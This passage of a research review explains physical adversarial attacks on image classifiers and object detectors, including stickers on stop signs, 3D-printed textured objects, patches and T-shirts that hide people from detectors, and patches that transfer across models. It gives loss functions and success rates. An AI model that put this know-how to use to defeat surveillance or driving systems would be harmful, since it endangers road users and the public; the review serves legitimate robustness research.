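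Solid objects are harder, because turning one hides part of its surface and distorts the rest. The team left the shape alone and altered the texture, the flat sheet of colours that a graphics program wraps around it. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted mixture of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole rendering is then a linear map of the texture x:

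t(x) = Wx + b

W is a table of weights with one row for each pixel of the picture, and b holds everything that does not depend on the texture, such as the background. If a pixel of the picture falls midway between two texture pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.6, its row contains 0.5 in the columns for those two pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the picture pixel has a value of 0.4. A pixel that shows only background has a row of zeros.

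The program uses the same weights to pass the slopes back to the texture. In the example, each of the two texture pixels receives half the slope of the picture pixel, while parts of the surface hidden in that pose receive nothing. Computing W and b for each new pose takes a lot of computation, so the team averaged over 40 poses at every step and replaced as few as eight of them between steps.

They made 200 textures this way, using ten digital models with 20 random target classes each. The network gave the target class in an average of 83.4% of renderings, with each texture tested in 100 random poses. The standard deviation was 21.7 points, and a long tail of textures did much worse than average.

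For the physical test, the team printed two of the objects on a colour 3D printer, a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso". The printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so the team added random errors in each colour channel to the distribution. They also added camera noise and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. Then they walked around each object and took 100 photographs of it.

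The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was right in two. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100, gave another wrong label in 31, and was right in ten. It labelled prints with the ordinary texture correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close in meaning to the target label, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle, or "coffee" for the baseball.

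These results answer the objection about angle much better than the one about distance. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, whereas Lu's team had tripled the distance. The turtle is also not strictly a patch, because the attack altered its whole surface and was designed to keep the change small.

### Stickers on a stop sign

An attack on a road sign has to work at a range of distances, because the car is moving towards it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a later version of the road-sign study mentioned earlier, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) set out to fool a classifier throughout a car's approach. They suspected that synthetic transformations alone would miss physical effects, so their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), combines real photographs with synthetic changes.

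The attacker photographs the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Software adds variety by cropping the pictures at random, changing their brightness and distorting their geometry. For each picture xᵢ, an alignment function Tᵢ gives the computed pattern the same distortion as the sign. If the sign appears tilted by ten degrees, Tᵢ tilts the pattern by ten degrees too.

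A mask M confines the pattern to part of the sign. The team noticed that the mask's position affected the attack's success, and they found a good position in two passes. In the first, the mask covered the whole sign, and the program penalised the L1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. This penalty tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels because, unlike the L2 norm, the L1 norm does not fall when the same total change is spread over more pixels. Changing one pixel by 2 and changing two pixels by 1 each both give an L1 norm of 2, but the L2 norm is 2 for the single pixel and 1.41 for the pair. The remaining changes showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. The team then drew a new mask over those areas, shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art, and computed the final pattern with the L2 norm.

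The full problem is:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E [ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The pattern is δ, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises its size. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. In the last term, f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards that label. The program averages J over the real and synthetically varied pictures. It adds δ to the photograph instead of replacing the pixels, but the result was black and white stickers that hid the parts of the sign beneath them.

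The team trained two classifiers for the experiment. One recognised 17 common United States signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. The other was trained on German signs, with the German stop signs swapped for American ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The attack was targeted, so it had to make the American classifier label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" and the German one label it "Speed Limit 80".

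| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary figures come from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (about 1.5 to 12 metres), some as much as 60 degrees to the side. In the driving test, the team drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. In both tests the American classifier identified an unaltered sign correctly every time. When the stickers caused an error, the wrong label was often only slightly more probable than "Stop". At 5 feet and 45 degrees, "Speed Limit 45" had a probability of 0.37 and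 "Stop" 0.31.

At these rates, the majority vote that Lu's team relied on would favour the attacker, because the classifier gets most frames wrong. But the classifier did not have to find the sign, since Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame by hand to match the pictures used to compute the attack. When they cropped the stationary pictures more loosely and at random, the stickers' average success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. A detector has to find the sign unaided, and researchers disputed separately whether such stickers would fool one.

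The team had built both classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence about the software in any actual car. They also tried the method on Inception v3, a network built by others. A sticker on a microwave oven made the network label it a phone in 9 of 10 positions, and a sticker on a coffee mug made the network label it a cash machine in 10 of 14. The camera stayed closer to these smaller objects.

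### Printable colours and smooth patterns

The non-printability score comes from Sharif and colleagues' work on glasses. For a pattern that uses the colours p̂ and a printer that can produce the colours p, it is

NPS = Σ over p̂ of ( Π over p of |p̂ − p| )

For each colour in the pattern, the program measures the distance to every printable colour and multiplies the distances together to get a score. If the colour is printable, one of the distances is zero, so the score is zero. For a printer that can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pattern colour of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0, and one of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024.

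The formula gives the program a slope to follow, but it measures printability only roughly. Pure white, at 1.0, scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, which rates it as less printable than 0.7, even though white is 0.1 from the nearest printable grey and 0.7 is 0.2 away. The score also depends on the list of printable colours. Sharif's team photographed a printed palette, which gave more than 10,000 colours, and reduced these to 30 to keep the computation manageable.

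Another penalty, total variation, keeps the pattern smooth. Sharif's team used it in this form, where i and j number the rows and columns of pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ over i, j of √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Each term in the total variation penalty measures how much a pixel differs from the one below it and the one to its right. In a single row of four pixels, the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. If the camera moves back until each camera pixel averages two neighbouring pixels of the pattern, the first row becomes 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey, while the second becomes 0, 1 and keeps its contrast. The penalty therefore favours patterns that remain visible from further away and that a camera records more faithfully at close range.

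When Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted RP2 to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, they found that its penalty on the size of the change produced pixelated patterns, which failed at a distance, so they replaced it with a total variation penalty. They also moved and resized the sign at random during the optimisation, because a detector has to find a sign anywhere in the frame.

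*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds the pattern from clusters of neighbouring pixels, rather than only penalising sharp differences between them. This made the patches work better at different sizes, but they remained sensitive to lighting and pose.

### A stand-in for the world

EOT optimises a pattern for the transformations in the program, with no guarantee that it will work under others. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the true distribution of transformations would require a perfect model of all the physics involved, so they optimise over a proxy. They argue that a crude proxy was enough, because the turtle and the baseball fooled the network in real rooms under varied light. An expert could model the conditions more closely if an attacker needed a stronger guarantee.

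The printed turtle shows that a crude model can be enough, but two printed objects are too few to show how often it will be. Eykholt's team relied less on a model by using real photographs. Athalye's team objected that this requires a large set of photographs for each new object and that the method does not obviously extend to solid shapes. Neither team tested both approaches on the same object.

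Researchers still choose the transformations largely by custom. *Vision Transformers* (2025) rotates patches by up to 20 degrees, resizes them to between 25% and 125%, skews them, and varies their brightness, contrast and noise. Its range of sizes is wider than the one Athalye used for flat pictures, but the list of transformations is much the same. In their survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out that it is often unclear how much each transformation contributes. They cite Sava and colleagues, who tested 13 transformations separately in physical experiments.

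Colour is the easiest part of the proxy to replace with measurements. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, studied translucent dots stuck to the camera lens, which appear in the picture as faint blurs. They printed 50 colours and fitted a straight line for each colour channel:

observed value = k × printed value + b

They also fitted the size, opacity and softness of the dots to real photographs, then searched for an attack using only dots they knew they could make. A straight-line fit cannot capture every distortion. *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, instead trains a small neural network on a colour board and a photograph of its printed copy. The network predicts how each colour will look after printing and photography, and the optimisation uses these predicted colours. Without this correction, the patch lost much of its effect once printed.

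The most detailed study of printing so far concerns patches on vehicle roofs seen from the air. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and restricted the optimisation to what their printer had actually produced. They also calculated how much detail would reach the camera. If a decal has R pixels across a width of s metres, and each camera pixel covers g metres of ground, the number of decal pixels that fall within one camera pixel is

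ρ = R × g / s

The decal's pattern is 256 pixels across and covers 2 metres, while each camera pixel covers 0.056 metres of ground. Each camera pixel therefore spans about 7.2 pattern pixels, a ratio written as ρ. The camera records the decal as a square only 36 pixels wide, so the program blurs the pattern to match before pasting it into the scene.

Limiting a patch to printable colours did not always weaken it when Shrestha and colleagues compared patches optimised with otherwise identical settings. They subtracted the success rate of a control of the same size from that of each patch. On three of six networks that assign a class to every pixel, the patch limited to printable colours did better than the one with a uniform range of digital colours. It did worse on another such network, which takes the class as a written prompt, and on two of four detectors, though no patch had much effect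 on any detector.

Palettes with the same number of inks and similar lightness and colour strength, differing only in hue, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, so neither the number of inks nor the strength of the colours explained the difference. At least in this setting, the particular hues a printer can produce matter, and a generic list of printable colours may not account for them.

Researchers mostly simulate weather because its effects are harder to measure than those of ink. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) adds snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and changes of brightness to the whole image after the patch is in place, so the patch and its surroundings change together. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against pedestrian detectors in simulated sun, rain, fog, foggy rain and darkness, with 3,600 images per patch. The highest success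 rate, 79.17%, occurred both in foggy rain and on a clear night. Part of that rate may be due to poor visibility, which makes people harder to detect even without a patch. The tests also covered only distances of 8 to 12 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still lists lighting, viewing angle and environmental disturbances among the weaknesses of existing methods.

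According to *ALLUDE* (2026), researchers who use photorealistic simulators usually render the scene first and paste the patch onto the finished image, which overestimates attacks and underestimates defences. If they misplace the patch's corners by a couple of pixels, it can look very different from one frame to the next, which a real sticker would not. A pasted patch also ignores the scene's lighting, and may stop working when placed in the simulated world as an object. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that EOT, smoothness and printability help an attacker make a patch but do not measure how well the finished patch works. It keeps one patch unchanged and tests it from many viewpoints in a digital reconstruction of a real place.

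With either approach, researchers still have to print the patch and photograph it. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) made this argument about digital tests in general. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and photographed their decals, they detected no effect. Their test showed only that the true success rate was probably no higher than 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the printed decals might have worked as well as predicted or not at all.

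Other aerial studies disagree about how well printed patches work. In Shrestha's summary, Hartnett and colleagues found the attack much harder to carry out with printed patches than earlier work had suggested, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* reports a large gap between digital and printed results. But Du and colleagues, who put patches on and around real cars and allowed for distance and atmospheric conditions, reported that their patches worked.

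## Patches that hide objects from detectors

Eykholt's road-sign stickers fooled a classifier that was given images already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign as well as label it, so an attacker has far more outputs to control.

### Thousands of candidate boxes

YOLOv2, the detector that most of the early experiments attacked, divides a picture into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object), and a probability for each of 80 classes. Faster R-CNN, the other common target, uses one network to propose regions that may contain an object and a second network to classify each region.

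Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap the same object. If an attack suppresses only the most confident box, the detector keeps the next most confident one instead.

The attacker therefore needs a loss that takes all the boxes into account, and the right loss depends on the goal. To hide a stop sign from YOLOv2, Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the picture:

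J = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, stop sign)

Suppose three boxes on the sign have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.25. The program first lowers the 0.9. Once that value drops below 0.7, the second box has the highest probability, so the program lowers that one. It keeps lowering whichever is highest until all three are under 0.25.

To make YOLOv2 report a stop sign that was not there, the same team first raised a box's objectness to 0.2, then raised the probability that its contents were a stop sign. Their software discarded a box only if the product of the two was below 0.1, so a class probability of 0.5 was enough to keep the box.

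Changing a label requires a third kind of loss. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN by averaging the classification loss over all m regions that the first stage proposed:

minimise (1/m) Σ over regions r of L(r, target)

The loss L falls as the output of the detector's second stage, a classifier, moves towards the label the attacker wants. Between the first stage, which proposes regions, and the classifier, the detector discards overlapping regions in a step that has no usable gradient. The team therefore ran the first stage as usual, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed gradients only through the classifier. They repeated this each time they updated the pattern, because a changed pattern can lead the first stage to propose different regions.

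### The dispute over stop signs

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of Eykholt's altered signs and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, because the team thought the result too obvious to need statistics.

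Their explanation centred on cropping. Eykholt's classifier received a crop of the sign, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. If the crop is tight, a sign looks much the same from five metres as from ten, apart from some lost detail, so the attack hardly has to account for distance. A detector has to place its own boxes, and it places them loosely. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still count as correct, since the two boxes share 2/3 of a box's area and together cover 4/3. An adversarial pattern has to work wherever it falls inside such a box. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings, which a crop removes.

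Lu's team had claimed only that nobody had yet produced a pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. In December, the team computed three such patterns for Faster R-CNN from videos of real stop signs. When software pasted the patterns into the videos, the detector found the signs in no more than about 9% of frames. But when the team printed the patterns and stuck them to a real sign, only the one that altered the sign most made a clear difference. At medium distance, Faster R-CNN found that sign in 16% of frames, against 78% for an ordinary stop sign filmed for comparison. Close up, the figures were 81% and 91%. The ordinary sign was smaller, which should have made it harder to find, so the comparison may understate the effect. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign rarely worked.

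Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which presented photographs and a video of a stop sign with two stickers computed for YOLOv2. In the video, YOLOv2 detected the sign only when the camera was close, which they argued would be too late for a car to brake. The note gave no success rates, but the full paper in 2018 did, using videos filmed while approaching the sign from 30 feet (about 9 metres). With the stickers, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. With a poster covering the whole sign, it missed the sign in 85.6% and 72.5%. The results include no rate for an unaltered sign filmed the same way, so it is unclear how many of these misses the patterns caused. In a preliminary test of the opposite attack, the team put several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard,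 and YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

Chen's test had a better control, a real stop sign standing beside the altered one in a car park. The team had altered only the red area of the sign, leaving the lettering intact. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Over three runs, each with a different pattern, it recognised the altered sign in only one of 1,217 frames. Usually the sign went undetected instead of getting the label the attackers wanted. The pattern designed to produce "person" did so in 190 of 405 frames, and in 214 the detector found nothing there. The attack needed strong changes to the sign. In 15 photographs taken indoors from different positions, this pattern produced "person" 87% of the time, but a less conspicuous version did so only 13% of the time.

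Lu's October test showed that patterns computed for a road-sign classifier did not fool detectors, but the later tests used patterns computed for a detector, and these could fool it if the attacker altered the sign heavily. An attacker may have little reason to do this, though. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that it is far easier to put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This objection is weaker for a patch that can hide objects the attacker never touches.

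### Patches that need not touch the object

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, placed a small square patch in the top left corner of each picture and tried to stop the detector from finding anything else. This can work because a detector's output for a box also depends on pixels outside it. In YOLO, for example, each cell uses features computed from much of the image. In the targeted version, they adjusted the patch's pixels to bring the detector's output closer to a false answer in which the patch was the only object in the picture, with a label such as "tv".

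Liu's team reported mean average precision (mAP). Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 100 on one class, combining the share of real objects it finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The mAP is the mean of these scores over all classes. On a standard image collection with 20 classes, a "tv" patch of 20 by 20 pixels reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to 0.98. A targeted patch reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to 1.85.

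However, nobody could have printed these patches, because Liu's program did not keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. Lee and Kolter (2019) reported this in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* and tested both Liu's method and their own on YOLOv3, with and without that limit. The table gives the mAP at a low confidence threshold.

| Patch | Any pixel values, fixed in one corner | Valid colours, varying place, size and angle |
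|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Liu's method | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter's method | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The second test was harder in several ways, so the colour limit may not explain the whole difference between the columns. But under the same conditions, Lee and Kolter's patch did much more damage than Liu's.

Lee and Kolter suggest that the reason is the loss. Liu trained the patch towards a false answer in which the only object is at the patch, usually within a single grid cell. The detector can match that answer quite well by finding the patch, with little penalty for finding everything else too. Lee and Kolter kept the true answer and maximised the detector's error against it. Every cell that overlaps a real object then contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses every object.

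Confident false boxes also lower mAP, so a low score does not prove that the detector missed objects. Lee and Kolter's webcam test gives more direct evidence. They printed their patch on ordinary paper, held it in front of a camera running YOLOv3, and found that it could suppress detections elsewhere in the view, including those of moving objects. The patch had less effect on distant objects and failed to suppress some that the detector had found with high confidence. They gave no success rate for the printed patch.

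### Hiding a person

Stop signs all look alike, whereas people differ in build, clothing and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of their body. They minimised this loss:

L = L_obj + α L_nps + β L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. L_nps and L_tv are printability and smoothness penalties like Sharif's, and the team set the weights α and β by trial. The printability penalty adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour, which avoids a flaw in Sharif's product formula. If a printer can produce greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, white (1.0) now scores 0.1 and a grey of 0.7 scores 0.2, so the colour closer to a printable one gets the lower penalty.

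The program first ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians to draw a box around each person. It then pasted the patch onto the middle of each person, with random changes in size, angle and lighting, and adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the loss. Because the detector supplies the boxes, the method needs no hand-labelled pictures, so an attacker could use footage of the place they intend to enter.

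Thys's team also made patches to lower the "person" probability instead of the objectness, and others to lower the product of the two. They pasted each patch into new photographs and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product of both | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

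The first figure is necessarily 100%, because YOLOv2's own detections served as the correct answers. Lowering the "person" probability tended to make YOLOv2 assign the person to another class. When the program lowered the product, one patch ended up looking like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. A printed patch hid people in video footage when they held it in the right position, but the team did not measure how often this worked.

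Wu and colleagues used a loss that lowers many boxes at once:

L = average of Σ over boxes i of max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is a box's raw score, which is positive when the detector classifies the box as containing a person. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The program therefore gives the most weight to lowering the highest scores and none to lowering those already well below the threshold.

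A plain grey rectangle and a detail from a Seurat painting that closely resembled the computed patch served as stricter controls than random noise. YOLOv2's average precision for people was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with the grey rectangle over each person, 43.4 with the Seurat detail, and 10.7 with the computed patch. Looking like the computed patch was therefore not enough to reproduce its effect.

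For some other classes, covering the object caused most of the drop in detection. In a test on 20 classes, the grey rectangle alone reduced the average precision for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 3.0, and a patch computed for people reduced it to 2.0. For people, the grey rectangle reduced it from 83.3 to 35.8, and the computed patch reduced it to 5.5. Without the grey control, the aeroplane result would have looked like strong evidence that the computed pattern was effective.

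### Clothes that fold

A piece of cardboard stays flat, but a T-shirt creases as its wearer moves. To model this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed a person moving in it, and matched the corners of the squares from one frame to another. They then used a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, to estimate how far every other point on the cloth had moved. For a point with coordinates φ and ψ, the movement in one direction is

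Δ = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ over corners i of cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

Here rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the cloth as a whole, and the sum adds local bends. The program fits the coefficients a and c to the measured movement of the corners. It can then apply realistic creases to a candidate pattern and average over them, much as EOT averages over viewing angles.

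Xu's finished T-shirt design evaded YOLOv2 in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. Thys's patch, printed on a T-shirt, had a success rate of only 18%. The two designs differed in more than their treatment of folds, but a version of Xu's design computed without the spline used to model folds also did poorly.

Xu's team also designed a T-shirt to fool both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Minimising the average loss across the two could produce a pattern that always hid the wearer from one detector but never from the other, so the team gave more weight during optimisation to whichever detector the pattern was fooling less.

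*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) modelled body curvature and partial obstruction as well as wrinkles. It reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people in motion. Its tests differed from Xu's, so the figures cannot be used to judge which garment was better.

All these clothing results are now mainly of historical interest, since YOLOv2 dates from 2016. In the 2026 studies described earlier, *AdvSerial*'s patches did well against pedestrian detectors in some simulated conditions, but Shrestha's vehicle-roof decals barely affected detectors. The targets and camera positions were too different for these results to show whether newer detectors are harder to fool in general.

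### Patches that pass for ordinary pictures

Most patches against detectors are conspicuous. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that they stand out especially on traffic signs, because the signs' designs are so plain. Patches are less noticeable on clothing, because people often wear shirts with pictures on them. Several teams have therefore tried to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a dog.

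Brown's team had disguised their sticker by penalising any departure from a tie-dye design. The newer method uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. One common kind is the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real photographs. The attacker leaves the trained generator G unchanged and searches for the latent vector z whose picture best hides the person. In outline, the problem is

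minimise over z: L_obj(G(z))

The program backpropagates gradients through the detector to the patch's pixels, then through the generator to z. A change to z might alter the dog's pose or coat colour, but it cannot adjust one pixel independently of the rest. As long as z stays within the range the generator handles well, the result should still look like a dog.

*AdvART* (2023) tested an earlier method based on two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN, from several starting vectors and found that it did not always produce a natural-looking patch. The method also limits the attacker to the kinds of object the GANs were trained to generate.

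This restriction can weaken the attack. Wu's patches measured 250 by 150 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the program could adjust 112,500 values. A latent vector may have only a few hundred. In the earlier two-pixel example, the upright patch scored 3a − 2b, and the best patch, (1, 0), scored 3. If a generator could produce only uniform patches, with a equal to b, its best patch would be (1, 1), which scores 1. A pixel search could in principle find any picture the generator can produce, so the best generated patch cannot beat the best unrestricted one on the same loss.

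In practice, neither search is sure to find its best patch, and a better generator can help. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step, and reports stronger attacks than the earlier methods it was compared with on every detector tested. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) searches such a model's compressed representations of pictures. It claims its patches look more natural than those of similar methods, but describes their attack strength only as competitive.

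Claims that a patch looks natural need to be tested with human judges. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) asked 40 people to rate three of its own patches and six made by two earlier methods, from 1 (least natural) to 7 (most natural), and also compared the results with authentic images. *Diffusion to Confusion* first showed participants examples of what it meant by a natural patch. Participants then voted on individual images, and the new patches scored closest to real pictures. In a second part, they chose the more natural patch from pairs computed for the same detector, one made with the new method and one with an earlier method by Hu and colleagues.

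Showing examples first may have taught participants to look for the features the researchers had in mind. In both surveys, people also judged the patches as pictures rather than seeing someone wear one in a crowd. A dog patch that looks natural on a screen may still attract attention when it covers most of a person's chest.

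## Whether patches work on other models and on products in use

Most of the teams described so far tested a patch on the model they had used to make it. Fooling a product in use is harder for two reasons. The maker usually keeps the model secret, so the patch has to work on a network it wasn't optimised for. The product also gets its images from a camera, so the patch has to work in the physical world. An attack that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other. Athalye's turtle worked in real rooms, but only on the network it was designed to fool. In Brown's held-out test, a patch fooled an unfamiliar network, but the test used image files.

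### Why an attack transfers at all

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces transfer to the training data. Photographs contain many patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. Suppose the cat photographs in a collection tend to have a faint, fine texture that the dog photographs lack. Two networks of different design, each trained on half of the collection, can both learn to rely on that texture. Adding this texture to a picture of a dog may then fool both networks.

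Some researchers attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, according to an overview in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020). If two networks separate cats from dogs in nearly the same place, a change that crosses one network's boundary will often cross the other's. This explanation is compatible with the first, since networks that learn the same features tend to have similar boundaries.

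Attacks do not always transfer between networks trained on the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that they hardly transferred between networks trained for different objectives, such as labelling pictures and filling in hidden parts of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks transferred better when computed on a network trained to resist small changes, and much better when they were targeted. Its explanation is that different networks have more of their robust features in common. All this work concerns faint changes to whole images, so applying it to patches is an inference.

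### How attackers raise the odds

The usual method, as with Brown's sticker, is to optimise one patch on several models at once, called an ensemble, in the hope that it will exploit whatever they have in common. With p for the patch, the problem is

minimise over p: E [ Σ over models m, Σ over images j of L( xⱼ with p pasted in, target; m ) ]

Suppose a patch has two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and an attack succeeds when its score is above zero. Model A gives the score 2a + b and model B gives 2a − 2b. An attacker who knows only A chooses (1, 1), which scores 3 on A but 0 on B, so the patch fails on B. An attacker who knows both models can maximise the sum of their scores, 4a − b, by choosing (1, 0), which scores 2 on each. That patch will also work on any third model that responds to the first pixel in the same way.

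Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on the detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and tested it on a third, SSD. On a standard image collection, SSD's mAP was 52.1 with a plain white patch and 32.1 with the optimised patch. YOLOv5's mAP was 53.8 with the white patch and 23.6 with the optimised one, so the patch's effect was about a third smaller on SSD. An older patch made on YOLOv5 alone reduced SSD's mAP to 37.5.

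Zhu's program also shifts weight away from the detector with the larger loss during optimisation. Xu's team had done the opposite for their T-shirt. The adjustment seems to matter little here, because removing it changed no detector's mAP by more than 0.4 points.

Attackers can also target a network's internal features instead of its final output. They design the patch to push the values in a middle layer away from those the original picture produces, assuming that other networks compute something similar at that stage. Zhu and colleagues say their method uses such features, but the loss function they publish contains only the detector's confidence, its class scores and the smoothness of the patch. None of their tests measures the features' contribution separately.

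### Ten patches and 127 classifiers

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) report the largest measurement of patch transfer between classifiers in *ImageNet-Patch*. They made ten patches, each with a different target class, on an ensemble of three small networks. Each patch covered 5% of the picture. They used software to paste each one at random angles and positions into 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then ran 127 classifiers on the results. The table shows eight of the classifiers, including the three used to make the patches.

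| Classifier | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target class given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 (used) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist faint attacks | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
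| Network trained on far more pictures | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The targeted attack mostly failed to transfer. Pintor and colleagues give detailed figures for twelve networks that were not used to make the patches, and on these the patches produced the target class in 0.3% to 10.6% of cases. The target was more often among a network's five most probable classes, as it was 33% of the time for GoogLeNet.

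The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the patches landed near the middle of the picture and could have covered the object. Pintor's team therefore repeated the test with random patches. A network's accuracy with random patches was close to a linear function of its accuracy on clean pictures, and the computed patches disturbed that relationship. But the team shows the comparison only in graphs and gives no average for the random patches, so it is unclear how much of GoogLeNet's 23-point fall came from patches covering the object.

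An attacker could also make much better patches than these. The team used three old, small networks and about 20 training pictures per patch because they wanted a quick test for new models. They recommend attacking a model directly to measure its robustness accurately.

### Patches on photographs of real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, asked how much of a patch's success depends on an unrealistic picture. They took 14,651 traffic signs from street photographs and worked out, for each one, how a sticker on it would look. Software found the corners or edges of the sign and gave the patch the same perspective. It then matched the light with

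new value = α × patch value + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.7 and 0.3 on a shaded sign, α is 0.4 and β is 0.3. A black patch pixel then becomes 0.3 and a white one 0.7, so the pattern loses 60% of its contrast. The team chose these methods by comparing rendered patches with photographs of 44 real ones.

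They optimised one patch for each type of sign, with full access to the detector, and compared the results with those from the common shortcut of pasting a drawing of a sign onto a background. An attack succeeded if the detector identified the sign correctly without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch. The small patch was 10 inches square (about 25 centimetres), and the large one was two 10-by-20-inch rectangles.

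| Detector | Small patch, drawn sign | Small patch, real sign | Large patch, drawn sign | Large patch, real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
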